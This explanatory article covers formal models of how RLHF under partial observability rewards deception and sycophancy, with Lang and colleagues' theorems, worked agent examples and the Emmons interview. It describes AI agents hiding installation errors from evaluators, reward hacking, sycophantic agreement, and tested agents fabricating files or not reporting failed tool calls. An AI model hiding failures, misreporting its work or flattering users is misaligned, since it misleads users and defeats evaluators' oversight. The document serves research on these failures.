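# Formal models of deception and sycophancy from human feedback under partial observability

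## Learning from evaluators who see only part of the result

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgments of its outputs. People compare answers and pick the better one, a second model learns to predict their picks, and the system is then trained to produce answers that the second model scores highly. Developers use RLHF where nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, which covers much of what a chat assistant does. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, credits RLHF with the success of ChatGPT. RLHF is now one of several training stages, alongside newer methods that reward solutions a computer can check.

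The method has the same limits as its evaluators. An evaluator may be a paid annotator, a user, or a model that imitates either. Evaluators often see only part of what an assistant did or caused, and some prefer answers that agree with them. Several groups of researchers have built mathematical models of what training on such judgments rewards. The assistant ends up hiding its failures in some of these models and repeating the user's opinions in others.

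### From comparisons to a trained model

The modern procedure goes back to *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), in which a human overseer compared short stretches of a simulated agent's behavior. A simulated figure learned to do a backflip from about 900 of these comparisons, which took one person less than an hour, according to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017).

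In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) set the pattern for training language models on human preferences. They hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote sample answers for the language model GPT-3 to imitate. A policy maps a situation to a distribution over actions, here a prompt to a distribution over answers, and the model trained on the sample answers was the base policy, the starting point for training on preferences. The contractors then ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt, and each ranking yielded a set of pairwise comparisons. The researchers used these comparisons to fit a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. Finally, they trained the policy to produce answers with high numbers. The contractors preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained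 this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was over a hundred times larger.

Turning choices into numbers takes an assumption about how people choose. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry rule. Each answer has some value v to the evaluator, and the chance that the evaluator prefers A to B depends only on the difference:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(k · (v(A) − v(B))), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

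The function σ, called the sigmoid, turns any number into a probability. A difference of zero gives 50%, and a large positive difference gives nearly 100%. The constant k is the sharpness of the evaluator's choices: near zero the evaluator is flipping a coin, and at high k the answer with the higher value almost always wins. (Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, write this constant as β, a letter that the training step below needs for something else.)

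An evaluator who has not read a long contract compares two summaries of it. Summary A reads well but leaves out a penalty clause, and summary B is clumsier but includes it. The evaluator values A at 3 and B at 2, and so picks A with probability σ(1), or 73%, when k = 1, and 95% when k = 3. Someone who has read the contract still values B at 2 but values A at only 1, and picks A 27% of the time when k = 1.

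Fitting the reward model means choosing scores r that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The loss to minimize for each pair is −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). Adding the same number to every score leaves the differences unchanged, so the scores have no natural zero, and their scale absorbs k.

Real evaluators are noisy. The contractors who produced the training data for Ouyang and colleagues agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. If every pair had been equally hard and everyone had chosen independently, each person would have picked the generally favored answer in about 84% of cases. Noise like this does limited damage because it averages out over many thousands of comparisons. But if none of the evaluators has read the contract, the error from the missing penalty clause persists, and more data only makes the reward model's estimate that A beats B by one point more precise.

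Then comes the training of the policy. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, write the objective as

average reward − (1/β) · KL(new policy ‖ base policy)

KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the new distribution over answers has moved from the old one. The penalty is needed because the reward model is wrong in places, and a policy that maximizes the learned reward alone may exploit those errors, according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). This is called reward hacking, where a policy scores high on the training reward without achieving what the reward was meant to measure. The number β is the optimization pressure. A large β weakens the penalty, so the policy can move further from its base to increase its reward. Many sources, including Ouyang and colleagues, instead multiply the penalty by β, so a large β strengthens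 it.

Best-of-N sampling also applies optimization pressure, but without any further training. The unchanged base model writes N answers to a prompt, and the reward model picks the one to show. Suppose 5% of the model's answers contain a flaw that the reward model scores above any answer without it. A single random answer has the flaw 5% of the time, but the best of 16 has it 56% of the time, because only one of the 16 needs to contain it. Selection makes the flaw more frequent even though the reward model's error hasn't changed.

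### Who judges, and what they cannot see

Annotators are paid to rate answers to other people's questions, while user feedback comes from the person who asked, for instance through a thumbs-up button. Ouyang and colleagues point out that their contractors "are not the users who generated the prompts", so the two groups may differ on what a prompt meant. Developers also combine feedback sources. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes training on a weighted combination of reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer.

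Users and strangers each have advantages as judges of an answer. A user knows the situation behind the question and can tell whether the advice fits it, but also has opinions and feelings that are tied to the answer. A stranger has less at stake but knows less about the situation. Lambert lists an open question that he traces to the researcher John Schulman, which is whether the person who writes a prompt should also compare the answers. Separating the two jobs might avoid sycophancy, but it makes feedback on long conversations impractical because somebody has to keep the conversation going in real time.

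*From Preference Data to Personalization*, a Meta paper by Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), provides some evidence that the choice of judge matters. The researchers graded answers in three public preference datasets by how far they validated the user. For claims about morals or relationships that the grader had marked as invalid, they calculated the share of comparisons in which the more validating answer was preferred, minus the share in which the less validating one was. The difference was +23.4 percentage points in Chatbot Arena, where real users vote on answers to their own prompts. It was +3.4 points in an Anthropic dataset whose paid workers chose as if they had written the request, and −2.3 points in a dataset that recruited annotators in five countries to study differences in values. The datasets also differ in their prompts and answers, so the comparison does not isolate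 the effect of who is judging. Across all kinds of claims, there was a weak preference for validation.

What evaluators don't see depends on the task. They may not see what happens during a tool call, an action the assistant takes in other software. Lang and colleagues give the example of ChatGPT reading web pages. The user sees the answer but not the pages, yet can still rate the answer thumbs up or thumbs down, and OpenAI's privacy policy allows the company to train on that rating.

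Long source texts also limit what evaluators see. An evaluator with two minutes and a 60-page report has to judge a summary without having read the original. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) counts limits on time and attention as a form of partial observability, which means that the evaluator observes only part of what bears on the value of the result. More time may not solve the problem, since the paper reports an experiment by Saunders and colleagues (2022) in which evaluators with no time limit still missed over half of the critical errors in model-written summaries.

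Even diligent evaluators cannot observe consequences that happen after they rate an answer. Ouyang and colleagues at first asked their contractors to mark answers as potentially harmful, but dropped the question because it required too much guessing about how people would eventually use the text.

### Three flaws that call for different repairs

A reward can go wrong because the evaluator lacks information, because the evaluator prefers agreement, or because the score leaves something out.

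Scott Emmons, one of Lang's coauthors, gave Filan a household example of missing information in *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*. A child who is told to clean the house but wants to go and play sweeps the dirt under the couch. The parents want a clean house and would object if they looked under the couch, so the remedy is to let them look. OpenAI had a similar case in 2017, when a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned to place its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The researchers added thick white lines to the picture so that evaluators could judge depth, which solved this particular problem.

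Showing evaluators more evidence does not fix a preference for agreement. A writer who gets two reviews of a draft may know that the harsh one is right and still go back to the kind reviewer next time. A developer can instead ask someone other than the writer, or correct the reward. Shapira and colleagues derive a penalty on agreement to subtract from the learned reward, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest rebalancing the comparisons before training.

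Someone with full information and no vanity can still produce an incomplete score. For example, a delivery company might pay its drivers per parcel, and the drivers might start leaving parcels in hedges. The manager knows about this and dislikes it, but the pay formula has no term for it. The company can add the missing term or reward the existing ones less strongly.

In practice the flaws overlap. A score may omit something because nobody could observe it. The flaws are harder to separate when a user with a false belief prefers the answer that confirms it. The user may enjoy the confirmation, or may lack information and think the confirming answer is accurate. The preference data are the same in both cases. Casper and colleagues treat biased evaluators and poorly informed ones as separate problems, but mention sycophancy under both. One could distinguish the two explanations by giving the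 user the facts and asking again. The preference should disappear if it came from a mistake, but remain if the user simply likes agreement.

### What counts as sycophancy

Shapira and colleagues define sycophancy as the tendency to affirm a user's stated or implied view even when it conflicts with factual accuracy or sound judgment. Agreeing with a user who is right is not sycophancy, so Bhattacharjee and colleagues speak of inappropriate agreement and check whether the user's claim is valid before they grade the response.

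The simplest form of sycophancy is agreeing with a false claim. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) gives the example of a model that agrees with a user who believes that 18 − 12 = 5. This counts as sycophancy in the test only if the model answers correctly when the user expresses no opinion, because otherwise it might simply not know the answer. A second form is abandoning a sound answer when the user objects. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) describes how researchers test for the first form by varying the user's opinion while keeping the task fixed, and for the second by getting an answer and then pushing back.

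Flattery is more about the person or their work than about any claim. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) distinguishes agreement, which is whether the model adopts a position, from praise, which is how favorably it rates the position or its author. A model can praise a user without agreeing with them, for example by saying that their arithmetic is wrong but their question is brilliant. Approving of the user's conduct is a third behavior. For example, a user describes a quarrel in which most people would find them at fault, and the assistant takes their side.

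In *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) reviewed 70 papers and surveyed 106 experts. Of the experts, 94.3% agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current systems, but they disagreed about which behaviors count as sycophancy, especially softened criticism and a reassuring tone. How sycophancy is defined affects how models rank. Google's Gemini ranked as the most sycophantic model on a benchmark that tests whether models give in to factual rebuttals, but as the least sycophantic on one built around personal advice. Ye and colleagues also cite experiments in which researchers steered agreement and praise independently inside a model, which suggests that the two do not share a single cause.

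This makes it harder to say what would count as a successful prediction. Shapira and colleagues measure sycophancy in their formal model as the rate of agreement with false views, so a theorem that this rate will rise implies nothing about flattery. Lang and colleagues derive two different failures, deceptive inflation (making a result look better than it is) and overjustification (doing worse at the task in order to look good). All of these models predict that, under stated conditions, training on flawed judgments makes some behavior more common. A developer deciding whether to pay for better-informed annotators would also want to know how large the effect is, and whether to look for hidden errors, false agreement or praise. Do the models predict only the direction of the effect, or also its size and form?

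## The hidden error message: deceptive inflation and overjustification

A user asks a software agent to install two programs, then reads the log, a text file of the commands' output. The second installation has failed. If the log contains an error message, the user gives a poor rating. But adding a short suffix to the command hides error messages, and an agent that tries it leaves a log with no trace of the failure. If users rate such logs higher, training reinforces using the suffix.

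Lang and colleagues built their model around this case, and it predicts both the direction and the form of the failure. If training on what evaluators see produces an agent worse than the ideal one, that agent must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

### When the evaluator sees everything

In the model, the agent's work is a sequence of states. A state covers everything that matters at one moment, such as which programs work and whether an installation has just failed. Each state has a reward, the number of points it is worth to the evaluator. The true return G of a sequence is the sum of its rewards, and J is a policy's average true return, with each possible sequence weighted by its probability under that policy.

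Suppose first that evaluators see entire sequences and choose between them by the Bradley-Terry rule, with G as the value of a sequence. Because σ is strictly increasing, each preference rate corresponds to exactly one difference in return. Unlimited comparisons would give every rate exactly, and therefore every difference, which determines G up to an additive constant. Lang and colleagues take this result from Skalse and colleagues (2023). The constant doesn't change which policy is best, because it shifts every policy's average return by the same amount.

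Real people's mistakes surely do not encode their values this precisely. Lang and colleagues call the assumption false but optimistic, and Filan reads it the same way in his interview with Emmons. If something goes wrong even when one could learn everything from the evaluators, the cause must be what they cannot see.

### When the evaluator sees only the log

Evaluators now see only an observation of each sequence, such as the log. Different sequences can produce the same log. If the log contains nothing about the second program, the agent may never have tried to install it, or it may have tried, failed and hidden the error. The evaluator's belief, B(t | o), is the probability they assign to sequence t after seeing observation o. This belief need not be reasonable, as the model only requires that the probabilities add up to one.

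The evaluator values a log at the average return of the sequences that might lie behind it, weighted by belief. If O(s) is the observation that sequence s produces, its apparent return is

G_obs(s) = Σ B(t | O(s)) · G(t), summed over all sequences t

Suppose stopping early is worth 1 point and a hidden failure is worth −5, and the evaluator finds both equally likely after a silent log. The evaluator then values the log at −2 on average, so both sequences have an apparent return, G_obs, of −2. J_obs is the average of G_obs over the sequences that a policy produces, whereas J is the average of their actual returns.

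The evaluator's choices still follow the Bradley-Terry rule, but with G_obs in place of G. Ordinary RLHF fits the reward model as if the evaluator had seen everything. Inverting σ therefore yields differences in G_obs, and with unlimited data the learned reward equals G_obs up to a constant. Policy training then maximizes J_obs. Lang and colleagues extend the argument to direct preference optimization, which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. A follow-up, *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025), derives the same G_obs from a more general framework. A developer who knew the evaluators' beliefs could sometimes recover G from G_obs, but ordinary RLHF does not attempt this.

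### Overestimation, underestimation and the two failures

The evaluator can err in two directions about a sequence:

E+(s) = max(0, G_obs(s) − G(s)), the overestimation error

E−(s) = max(0, G(s) − G_obs(s)), the underestimation error

At most one of E+ and E− is above zero for any single sequence, but a policy that produces many sequences can have positive averages for both. If answers are either right or wrong and the evaluator either accepts or rejects them, average E+ is the share of all answers that are wrong but accepted, and average E− is the share that are right but rejected.

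Both failures compare a policy with a reference policy. Lang and colleagues use the ideal policy, the one with the highest J, as the reference. A policy shows *deceptive inflation* if its average E+ and its J_obs are both higher than the reference policy's. It shows *overjustification* if its average E− and its J are both lower. In the interview, Emmons illustrates overjustification with the child who has to clean the house. The child carries the broom through the living room on every trip so that the parents can see the work. The detour takes time and disturbs the parents while they watch television.

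These definitions don't refer to intent. Filan pointed out that they make deception depend on how badly the evaluator reasons. Emmons responded with the example of a robot that opens a refrigerator door in front of someone who, for some odd reason, concludes that the whole house is clean. He said the definition makes most sense for policies produced by optimization. If opening the door earned the robot better ratings, training would find that behavior by trial and error, whether or not the robot knew what the person was thinking.

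Filan noted that the ideal policy used as a reference might inform people unusually well as a by-product of doing its job, and an ordinary policy would then count as deceptive merely for explaining less. Emmons and his coauthors had considered letting users of the definition choose any reference, but decided against it because a bad choice could change what the definition means.

### Why one of the two must occur

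By Theorem 4.5 of the paper, a trained policy that maximizes J_obs but not J must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, compared with an ideal policy that maximizes J but not J_obs. The theorem assumes that observations are deterministic, meaning that the same state always produces the same observation.

1. For every sequence, E+ − E− = G_obs − G. If the evaluator overrates the sequence, E+ is the whole gap and E− is zero. If the evaluator underrates it, E+ is zero and −E− is the gap. Averaging over a policy's sequences gives average E+ − average E− = J_obs − J.
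2. The trained policy has a higher J_obs than the ideal policy and a lower J. The difference J_obs − J is therefore larger for the trained policy.
3. By step 1, average E+ − average E− must be larger too. That can only happen if average E+ rose or average E− fell. A rise in E+, together with the higher J_obs, is deceptive inflation. A fall in E−, together with the lower J, is overjustification.

The same steps give an exact account of the change from the ideal policy to the trained one:

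rise in average E+ + fall in average E− = gain in J_obs + loss in J

The theorem is useful because it rules out any third kind of failure that leaves both errors unchanged. One can still object that it is close to trivial, since no reward based on appearances can separate a good state from a bad one that looks the same, and the rest is bookkeeping. The result also applies beyond RLHF. Emmons suspected in the interview that the trade-off arises wherever something maximizes how good people believe the world to be, and the lemma behind the theorem supports this. The lemma holds for any two policies where one looks better than the other but is worse, however they were produced. For example, the reference could be the base policy, and the other policy could be the same model with best-of-N selection.

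### An agent that hides its errors

In the paper's main example, the agent first installs the drivers for an Nvidia graphics card, which always works and is worth 1 point. It can then stop, or try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running computations on the card. This succeeds with probability p and is then worth 10 points. If it fails, the agent loses 5 points when the failure shows up in the log and 5 + r when the agent hides it, where r is how much the evaluator minds the hiding itself.

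A successful installation always appears in the log. If the log contains nothing about CUDA, the evaluator assigns probability h to the agent having hidden a failure and 1 − h to it having stopped after installing the drivers. The last column of the table uses p = 0.5, r = 1 and h = 0.5.

| After the drivers, the agent... | True average J | Apparent average J_obs | J and J_obs in numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
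| stops | 1 | 1 − h(5 + r) | 1 and −2 |
| installs CUDA and logs errors | 11 − 15(1 − p) | the same | 3.5 and 3.5 |
| installs CUDA and hides errors | 11 − (15 + r)(1 − p) | 11 − (1 − p)(10 + h(5 + r)) | 3 and 4.5 |

Training selects the policy that hides errors because it looks best, even though logging them is best for the user. Switching from logging to hiding raises J_obs by 1 and lowers J by 0.5. Average E+ rises from 0 to 1.5, which is deceptive inflation. This increase equals the combined size of the two changes, as the accounting rule requires.

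The point at which behavior switches is easy to find, because logging and hiding differ only when the installation fails. A logged failure leaves a total of 1 − 5 = −4. A hidden one leaves the silent log, worth 1 − h(5 + r) to the evaluator. Hiding therefore pays if 1 − h(5 + r) > −4, which rearranges to

h < 5 / (5 + r)

With r = 1 the threshold is 83%. An evaluator who thinks a silent log conceals a failure four times out of five still rewards the hiding, because the other explanation, that the agent stopped, is so much better than a visible failure. An evaluator who dislikes concealment more needs less suspicion to prevent it, and at r = 5 the threshold falls to 50%. The success probability p does not affect the threshold.

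A more suspicious evaluator does not always solve the problem, though. If p is below one third, CUDA is too likely to fail to be worth trying, and the ideal agent stops after installing the drivers. Take p = 0.1, r = 1 and a very suspicious evaluator with h = 0.9. Stopping has a true return of 1 but an apparent return of −4.4, because the evaluator takes the silence for a hidden failure. Installing CUDA with errors logged has a true and apparent return of −2.5. Training therefore selects the logged installation, which will probably fail, only because it looks better than stopping. This is overjustification, since average E− falls from 5.4 to 0 while the true return falls by 3.5.

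A more trusting evaluator does not help either, because below the threshold the agent attempts the installation and hides the likely failure. No value of h makes training select the ideal policy as long as the CUDA installation has any chance of succeeding. The evaluator cannot tell a hidden failure from having stopped but can see a success, so trying and hiding any failure always appears better than stopping.

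### An agent that shows too much

In the second installation example, the agent has installed the programming language Python and may then install NumPy, a library for numerical computing. By default, this installation prints nothing if it succeeds and an error if it fails. The agent can also request detailed output, which proves success but fills the log with text that the evaluator would rather not read. Installing NumPy earns 5 points, or 5 − r with detailed output, and a failed attempt loses 1 point. After a silent log, the evaluator assigns probability d to NumPy having been installed quietly and 1 − d to the agent having skipped it.

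The table leaves out the value of Python, which is the same in every row, and again uses p = 0.5 and r = 1.

| After Python, the agent... | J | J_obs | J_obs if d = 0.9 | J_obs if d = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| skips NumPy | 0 | 5d | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| installs it quietly | 5p − (1 − p) = 2 | 5pd − (1 − p) | 1.75 | −0.25 |
| installs it with a long log | (5 − r)p − (1 − p) = 1.5 | the same | 1.5 | 1.5 |

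The quiet installation is truly the best, but training never selects it. Skipping always leaves the silent log, while a quiet installation leaves it only when it succeeds and otherwise leaves an error. Skipping therefore looks better at every level of trust. The real contest is between skipping and the long log, and skipping looks better if 5d > (5 − r)p − (1 − p), or

d > (p(6 − r) − 1) / 5

With these numbers, the threshold is 0.3. A trusting evaluator ends up with an agent that does nothing and gets credit for an installation, while a distrustful one ends up with an agent that installs NumPy and fills the log with excessive proof.

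The case d = 0.9 also shows that the labels can fit awkwardly. Skipping NumPy is clearly deceptive inflation, with an average E+ of 4.5. Lang and colleagues also classify it as overjustification, because the ideal agent's small underestimation error of 0.25 disappears and the true return falls. But this agent has not tried to justify its behavior or show the evaluator anything. The formal term is broader than its name suggests, because it covers any loss of value that comes with less underestimation.

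Overjustification in the ordinary sense may even be welcome. Filan said he liked the idea of a robot that works to keep him informed, and he described the waste as a consequence of having to worry about deception. Emmons agreed that it could be seen as a tax on caution and would not class it as a new danger. He thought it works against deception, since the same training that rewards hiding failures also rewards correcting an unfairly low opinion of the agent. Filan compared it to costly signaling in economics, where people give something up to prove that they have some quality. Emmons noted that here the user bears the loss, while the agent gets its high rating either way.

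### How well the simulations matched

Lang and colleagues checked the thresholds with small simulations. They took the exact choice probabilities of a simulated evaluator for 28 pairs of sequences, fitted a reward for each state in 113,400 training updates, and computed the best policy for the fitted rewards. They kept p at 0.5 and varied the penalty r and the evaluator's belief. In the CUDA example, the agent switched exactly where the formula predicts. In the NumPy example, the agent's behavior matched the formula except in four settings, where it produced the long log although the formula predicted it would skip the installation.

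The four misses may occur because the simulated reward model gives each state a fixed score and adds up the scores. Installing Python must then add the same amount to every sequence's total. But in the apparent returns of the NumPy example, it adds 5d more if the log then shows nothing than if it shows a NumPy error. No set of state scores can reproduce this difference, so the fitted rewards are a compromise. The derivation of G_obs avoids this problem by assuming that the reward model can give any score to each whole sequence.

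The simulated evaluator follows the model by construction, so the agreement confirms the algebra and the training procedure but isn't evidence about how people read logs.

### An evaluator who knows the policy

The gap between J_obs and J disappears if the evaluator knows which policy produced the sequences and how the environment works, and reasons by Bayes' rule. Their belief after each log then matches how often each explanation is true for this policy. They still overrate some sequences and underrate others, but the errors cancel on average. In the CUDA example, such an evaluator facing an agent that always hides its errors would have h = 1, and the apparent return of hiding would drop to its true value. This evaluator could also rate the policy correctly without looking at any log.

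Lang and colleagues call this case unrealistic. One reason, discussed in the interview, is that evaluators give their ratings before training has finished, and the final policy depends on those ratings. Filan described the resulting circle, in which the robot will overjustify if he believes it has an 80% chance of being deceptive, and will deceive him if he believes the chance is 1%. In the NumPy example, someone who correctly understands the ideal agent knows that a silent log always means success, so d = 1. But skipping the installation earns the most reward under that same belief, so ratings based on an accurate belief about one agent can train the next agent to exploit that belief.

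Emmons and his coauthors had therefore considered choosing the evaluator's beliefs strategically, for the behavior they produce in the agent. This works in the CUDA example with p = 0.5, where an evaluator with r = 1 who holds h above 83% gets an agent that logs its errors. Because that agent never leaves a silent log, the evaluator never finds out whether the suspicion was justified. The approach fails in the NumPy example, where no level of trust leads to the ideal policy.

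Good reasoning also cannot replace missing evidence. Emmons gave the example of a robot that works in a room without a camera. Its owner may have perfectly calibrated beliefs about what usually happens there, but cannot rate the robot higher on days when it works well than on days when it works badly.

### Random observations, limited data and other ways of choosing

The theorem requires deterministic observations because it relies on RLHF recovering G_obs, which can fail when observations are random. Suppose evaluators open the full records at random, so that the same session looks worth 10 points half the time and −2 the other half. On average, it looks worth 4 points. Evaluators with k = 1 prefer it to a session worth 0 56% of the time, the average of σ(10) and σ(−2). But a reward model that inverts σ converts 56% into a difference of only 0.24 points. Training then no longer maximizes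 J_obs, and the theorem does not apply. This gap matters because random inspections are an obvious safeguard, although the accounting rule itself still holds.

The theorem also describes the end point of training, with unlimited comparisons and a policy that fully maximizes the learned reward. Actual training stops earlier, and the KL penalty keeps the policy near its base. The true and apparent returns may well rise together at first. The lemma is more useful here than the theorem because it applies at any stage of training. If the model looks better than its base policy but has become worse, at least one of the two failures has occurred relative to the base.

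Replacing the Bradley-Terry rule would not solve the problem. In one of the paper's appendix examples, an agent has three actions. Actions B and C lead to outcomes that look the same to the evaluators, and A leads to one that looks different. C is the best action, but it occasionally leads to A's outcome instead. If the evaluators' choices favor the look that B and C share, training selects B, which produces that look every time. If they favor A's look, training selects A. No preference rates would make training single out C.

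Lang and colleagues are more critical of their own model of human belief. It assumes that people assign probabilities to complete histories of a computer system and average over them, but at best people form expectations about a few features they care about, such as whether the program works.

### From a log file to a chat

In the model, observations depend on the state of the environment and not directly on the agent's actions. Lang and colleagues mention that this leaves out cases such as an AI system that manages someone's savings and assures the owner that they are growing while they shrink. The installation agents can suppress or lengthen the log but cannot write in it that CUDA works, whereas a chat assistant writes nearly everything the user reads.

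The state can include the assistant's words. "The installation failed and the assistant reported success" and "the installation succeeded and the assistant reported success" are then different sequences that look the same to the user. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) restates the result in roughly this way, with observations that can depend on the agent's actions as well as on the states, and the algebra still holds.

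The model lacks an account of how people respond to being told something. An evaluator can weigh a silent log by knowing how the software behaves, but the effect of a confident sentence from the assistant depends on how far the user trusts the assistant and how persuasive the wording is. The model allows any belief B, including that of a user who believes everything or nothing they are told. It cannot predict whether training will make an assistant lie more often, argue better or flatter. If an evaluator simply enjoys hearing that they are right, the model counts that enjoyment toward G rather than as an error.

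Many chats also have nothing hidden in the formal model's sense. Emmons gave the example of a user who asks ChatGPT who the first US president was, and who can see and judge the whole exchange. He expected the model to matter more as assistants browse the web and write code that nobody reads. He also hoped to cover evaluators who see everything but understand too little, such as a user who cannot program, or a chess player whose opponent looks further ahead. One could treat facts that these people fail to work out as facts they cannot observe, but Emmons acknowledged that the paper makes no precise claim about this.

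More recent tests of agents have found behavior close to the hidden error message. In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025), agents had to work with files they could not open. Kimi K2 failed to report the problem in 97.5% of cases, typically guessing or simulating an answer. GPT-4.1 did best, failing to report it in 27.5%. When a download failed, some agents made up the file. *DecepEval* (2026) describes agents that correctly registered a failed tool call but gave the recipient a conclusion that conflicted with it. Deception rates were higher when the situation gave agents an incentive. These tests measure how trained models behave, but do not trace the behavior to training on partial observations. Much of the behavior also consists of false statements, which the original formal model leaves out.

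Another objection, from *RLHS* (2025), is that Lang and colleagues count only the user's benefit during the interaction and ignore what the user does afterwards because of a false impression. In principle, a sequence of states could run for weeks and include those consequences. But the installation examples end when the agent stops working, and a hidden failure subtracts a fixed number of points no matter what the user later builds on the failed installation.

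### No prediction of size

Theorem 4.5 does not quantify how much value the user loses or how often an agent will deceive. Li and colleagues add a lower bound on the evaluator's error, J_obs − J. Because the trained policy looks at least as good as the ideal one, this error must grow by at least as much as the true return falls. In the CUDA example with p = 0.5, the overestimation grew by 1.5 points and the loss was 0.5. The bound follows from rearranging one inequality and does not determine whether the loss is small or large.

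Filan asked for a more practical theorem that a developer could use to work out how much deception falls when evaluators get a given amount of extra information. Emmons thought one could quantify the trade-off between the cost of better inspection tools and the improvement in the agent, but he and his coauthors had no such result. Filan saw a difficulty with measuring information in bits. Learning the exact shade of a robot's arm takes many bits and doesn't improve feedback, whereas a single bit on whether the robot has gone on a murderous rampage improves it a great deal. A useful theorem would have to count only information relevant to the reward.

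The size of the evaluator's error is a poor measure of how much the user loses. Another example in the paper's appendix has four outcomes in two pairs, and the evaluator can't tell the outcomes within a pair apart. With illustrative values, one pair is worth 10 and −30 and the other 4 and 2. An evaluator who considers both outcomes in a pair equally likely values the first pair at −10 and the second at 3. If trying for the outcome worth 2 occasionally leads to the one worth −30, training selects the outcome worth 4. The evaluator slightly underrates this outcome, at 3, and so has no reason to feel misled, but the user gets 6 points less than the best outcome would give. With other values, the trained agent can be ideal even though the evaluator overrates it. An audit that only checks whether evaluators overrate agents would miss the loss in the first case and wrongly flag the second.

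## What can be learned if the evaluator's beliefs are known

Ordinary RLHF treats a rating as a judgment of what the agent did, although the evaluator was rating what they believed it did. A developer who knew those beliefs could apply the rating to the believed behavior instead. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, by Leon Lang and Patrick Forré, returns to the example of the simulated robot hand. The evaluator approves of a hand that is only in front of the ball because they think it is holding the ball. Their approval is therefore evidence that holding the ball is good, and training can reward holding the ball.

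Lang and colleagues study how far this correction can go when the developer has unlimited comparisons from an evaluator and knows the evaluator's beliefs exactly. The answer depends on whether the evaluator's other ratings help to distinguish events that look the same.

### Two outcomes that look the same

Suppose an agent's work can end in outcome X, Y or Z. The evaluator can recognize Z, but X and Y look identical, and the evaluator considers them equally likely.

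| Probability the evaluator assigns to... | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| after seeing the look that X and Y share | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| after seeing Z | 0 | 0 | 1 |

This table is a small belief matrix, B, with one row for each observation and one column for each sequence of states. Its entries are the probabilities B(t | o). The value of an observation to the evaluator is the sum of the entries in its row, each multiplied by the true return of its sequence. If X is worth −4, Y is worth 10 and Z is worth 5, the observation that X and Y share has a value of 3, and the observation of Z has a value of 5.

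Comparisons reveal these two values, up to the usual additive constant. The developer then knows that X and Y average 3. Their true values, −4 and 10, fit this average, but so do 3 and 3, or 10 and −4. If the developer settles on 10 for X and −4 for Y, training selects X, which is the worst outcome.

The candidates differ from one another only by changes that cancel out in the evaluator's average, such as adding 14 to X and subtracting 14 from Y. If the evaluator gave X a probability of 80%, Y would have to change four times as much as X, in the opposite direction, for the changes to cancel. The changes that B maps to zero form its kernel, ker B.

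Noisy observations are easier to correct for than hidden ones. In another example from the paper, two outcomes are worth −1 and 2, and the evaluator's information points to the wrong one a third of the time. An evaluator who knows this and initially considers both outcomes equally likely values a sign of the worse outcome at 2/3 · (−1) + 1/3 · 2 = 0, and a sign of the better one at 1. These are two different averages of the same two unknowns, so the developer can solve for both, whereas X and Y give only one average for two unknowns. In the noisy case, the developer can recover both values even without knowing which sign the evaluator saw on each occasion, as long as they know the error rates.

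### What feedback can and cannot settle

Returns are sums of state rewards. This helps because the same state can occur in several sequences, so changing its reward affects all of them. Lang and colleagues write Γ for the map from state rewards to returns. Its image, im Γ, is the set of return functions that some reward could produce.

Their Theorem 5.2 states that a return function G̃ predicts the same choices as the true G exactly when

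G̃ = G + G′ + c, with G′ in both ker B and im Γ

Here c is a constant. The set of possible G′, written ker B ∩ im Γ, is the *ambiguity*.

If G̃ and G give the same choice probabilities, they also give the same differences in observation value, as with full observation, so their observation values differ only by a constant c. Each row of B sums to one, so B leaves constants unchanged and maps G̃ − G − c to zero. State rewards can produce G̃, G and any constant, so they can also produce this difference. Conversely, adding a G′ from the ambiguity to G leaves the observation values unchanged, so the evaluator would make the same choices.

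If the ambiguity contains only zero, comparisons determine the return as well as they would with full observation. Otherwise, more comparisons can't narrow down the remaining candidates, and the developer needs some other reason to choose among them.

### Why the hidden error stays ambiguous

A successful CUDA installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent added the suffix that hides errors. Both versions have a true return of 11, but the feedback determines only their average. If the evaluator considers them equally likely, returns of 31 with the suffix and −9 without it fit the feedback equally well. With p = 0.5 and r = 1, these returns give the agent that hides errors an average of 13 and the agent that logs them an average of −6.5. Training on these returns would favor hiding errors, even though the developer has modeled the evaluator's beliefs correctly.

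A developer would probably reject this candidate immediately, since a suffix that did nothing shouldn't be worth 40 points, but that judgment doesn't come from the ratings. It also doesn't remove all the ambiguity, because the silent log has the same problem. At h = 0.5, the log's value would still be −2 if the two underlying values were swapped, making stopping worth −5 and a hidden failure worth 1. With those values, hiding errors is again the best policy.

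### Why the long log does not

In the NumPy example, a silent log can mean that the agent installed NumPy quietly or that it skipped the installation. This ambiguity is similar to the earlier one, but here the value of skipping can be determined from other logs.

The agent can also try to install NumPy without Python, which visibly fails. Comparing this log with one where the agent did nothing shows that a failure lowers the rating by 1 point. The evaluator also rates logs in which Python installs successfully and NumPy then fails. Adding the lost point back gives the value of having Python alone, which is the value of skipping NumPy.

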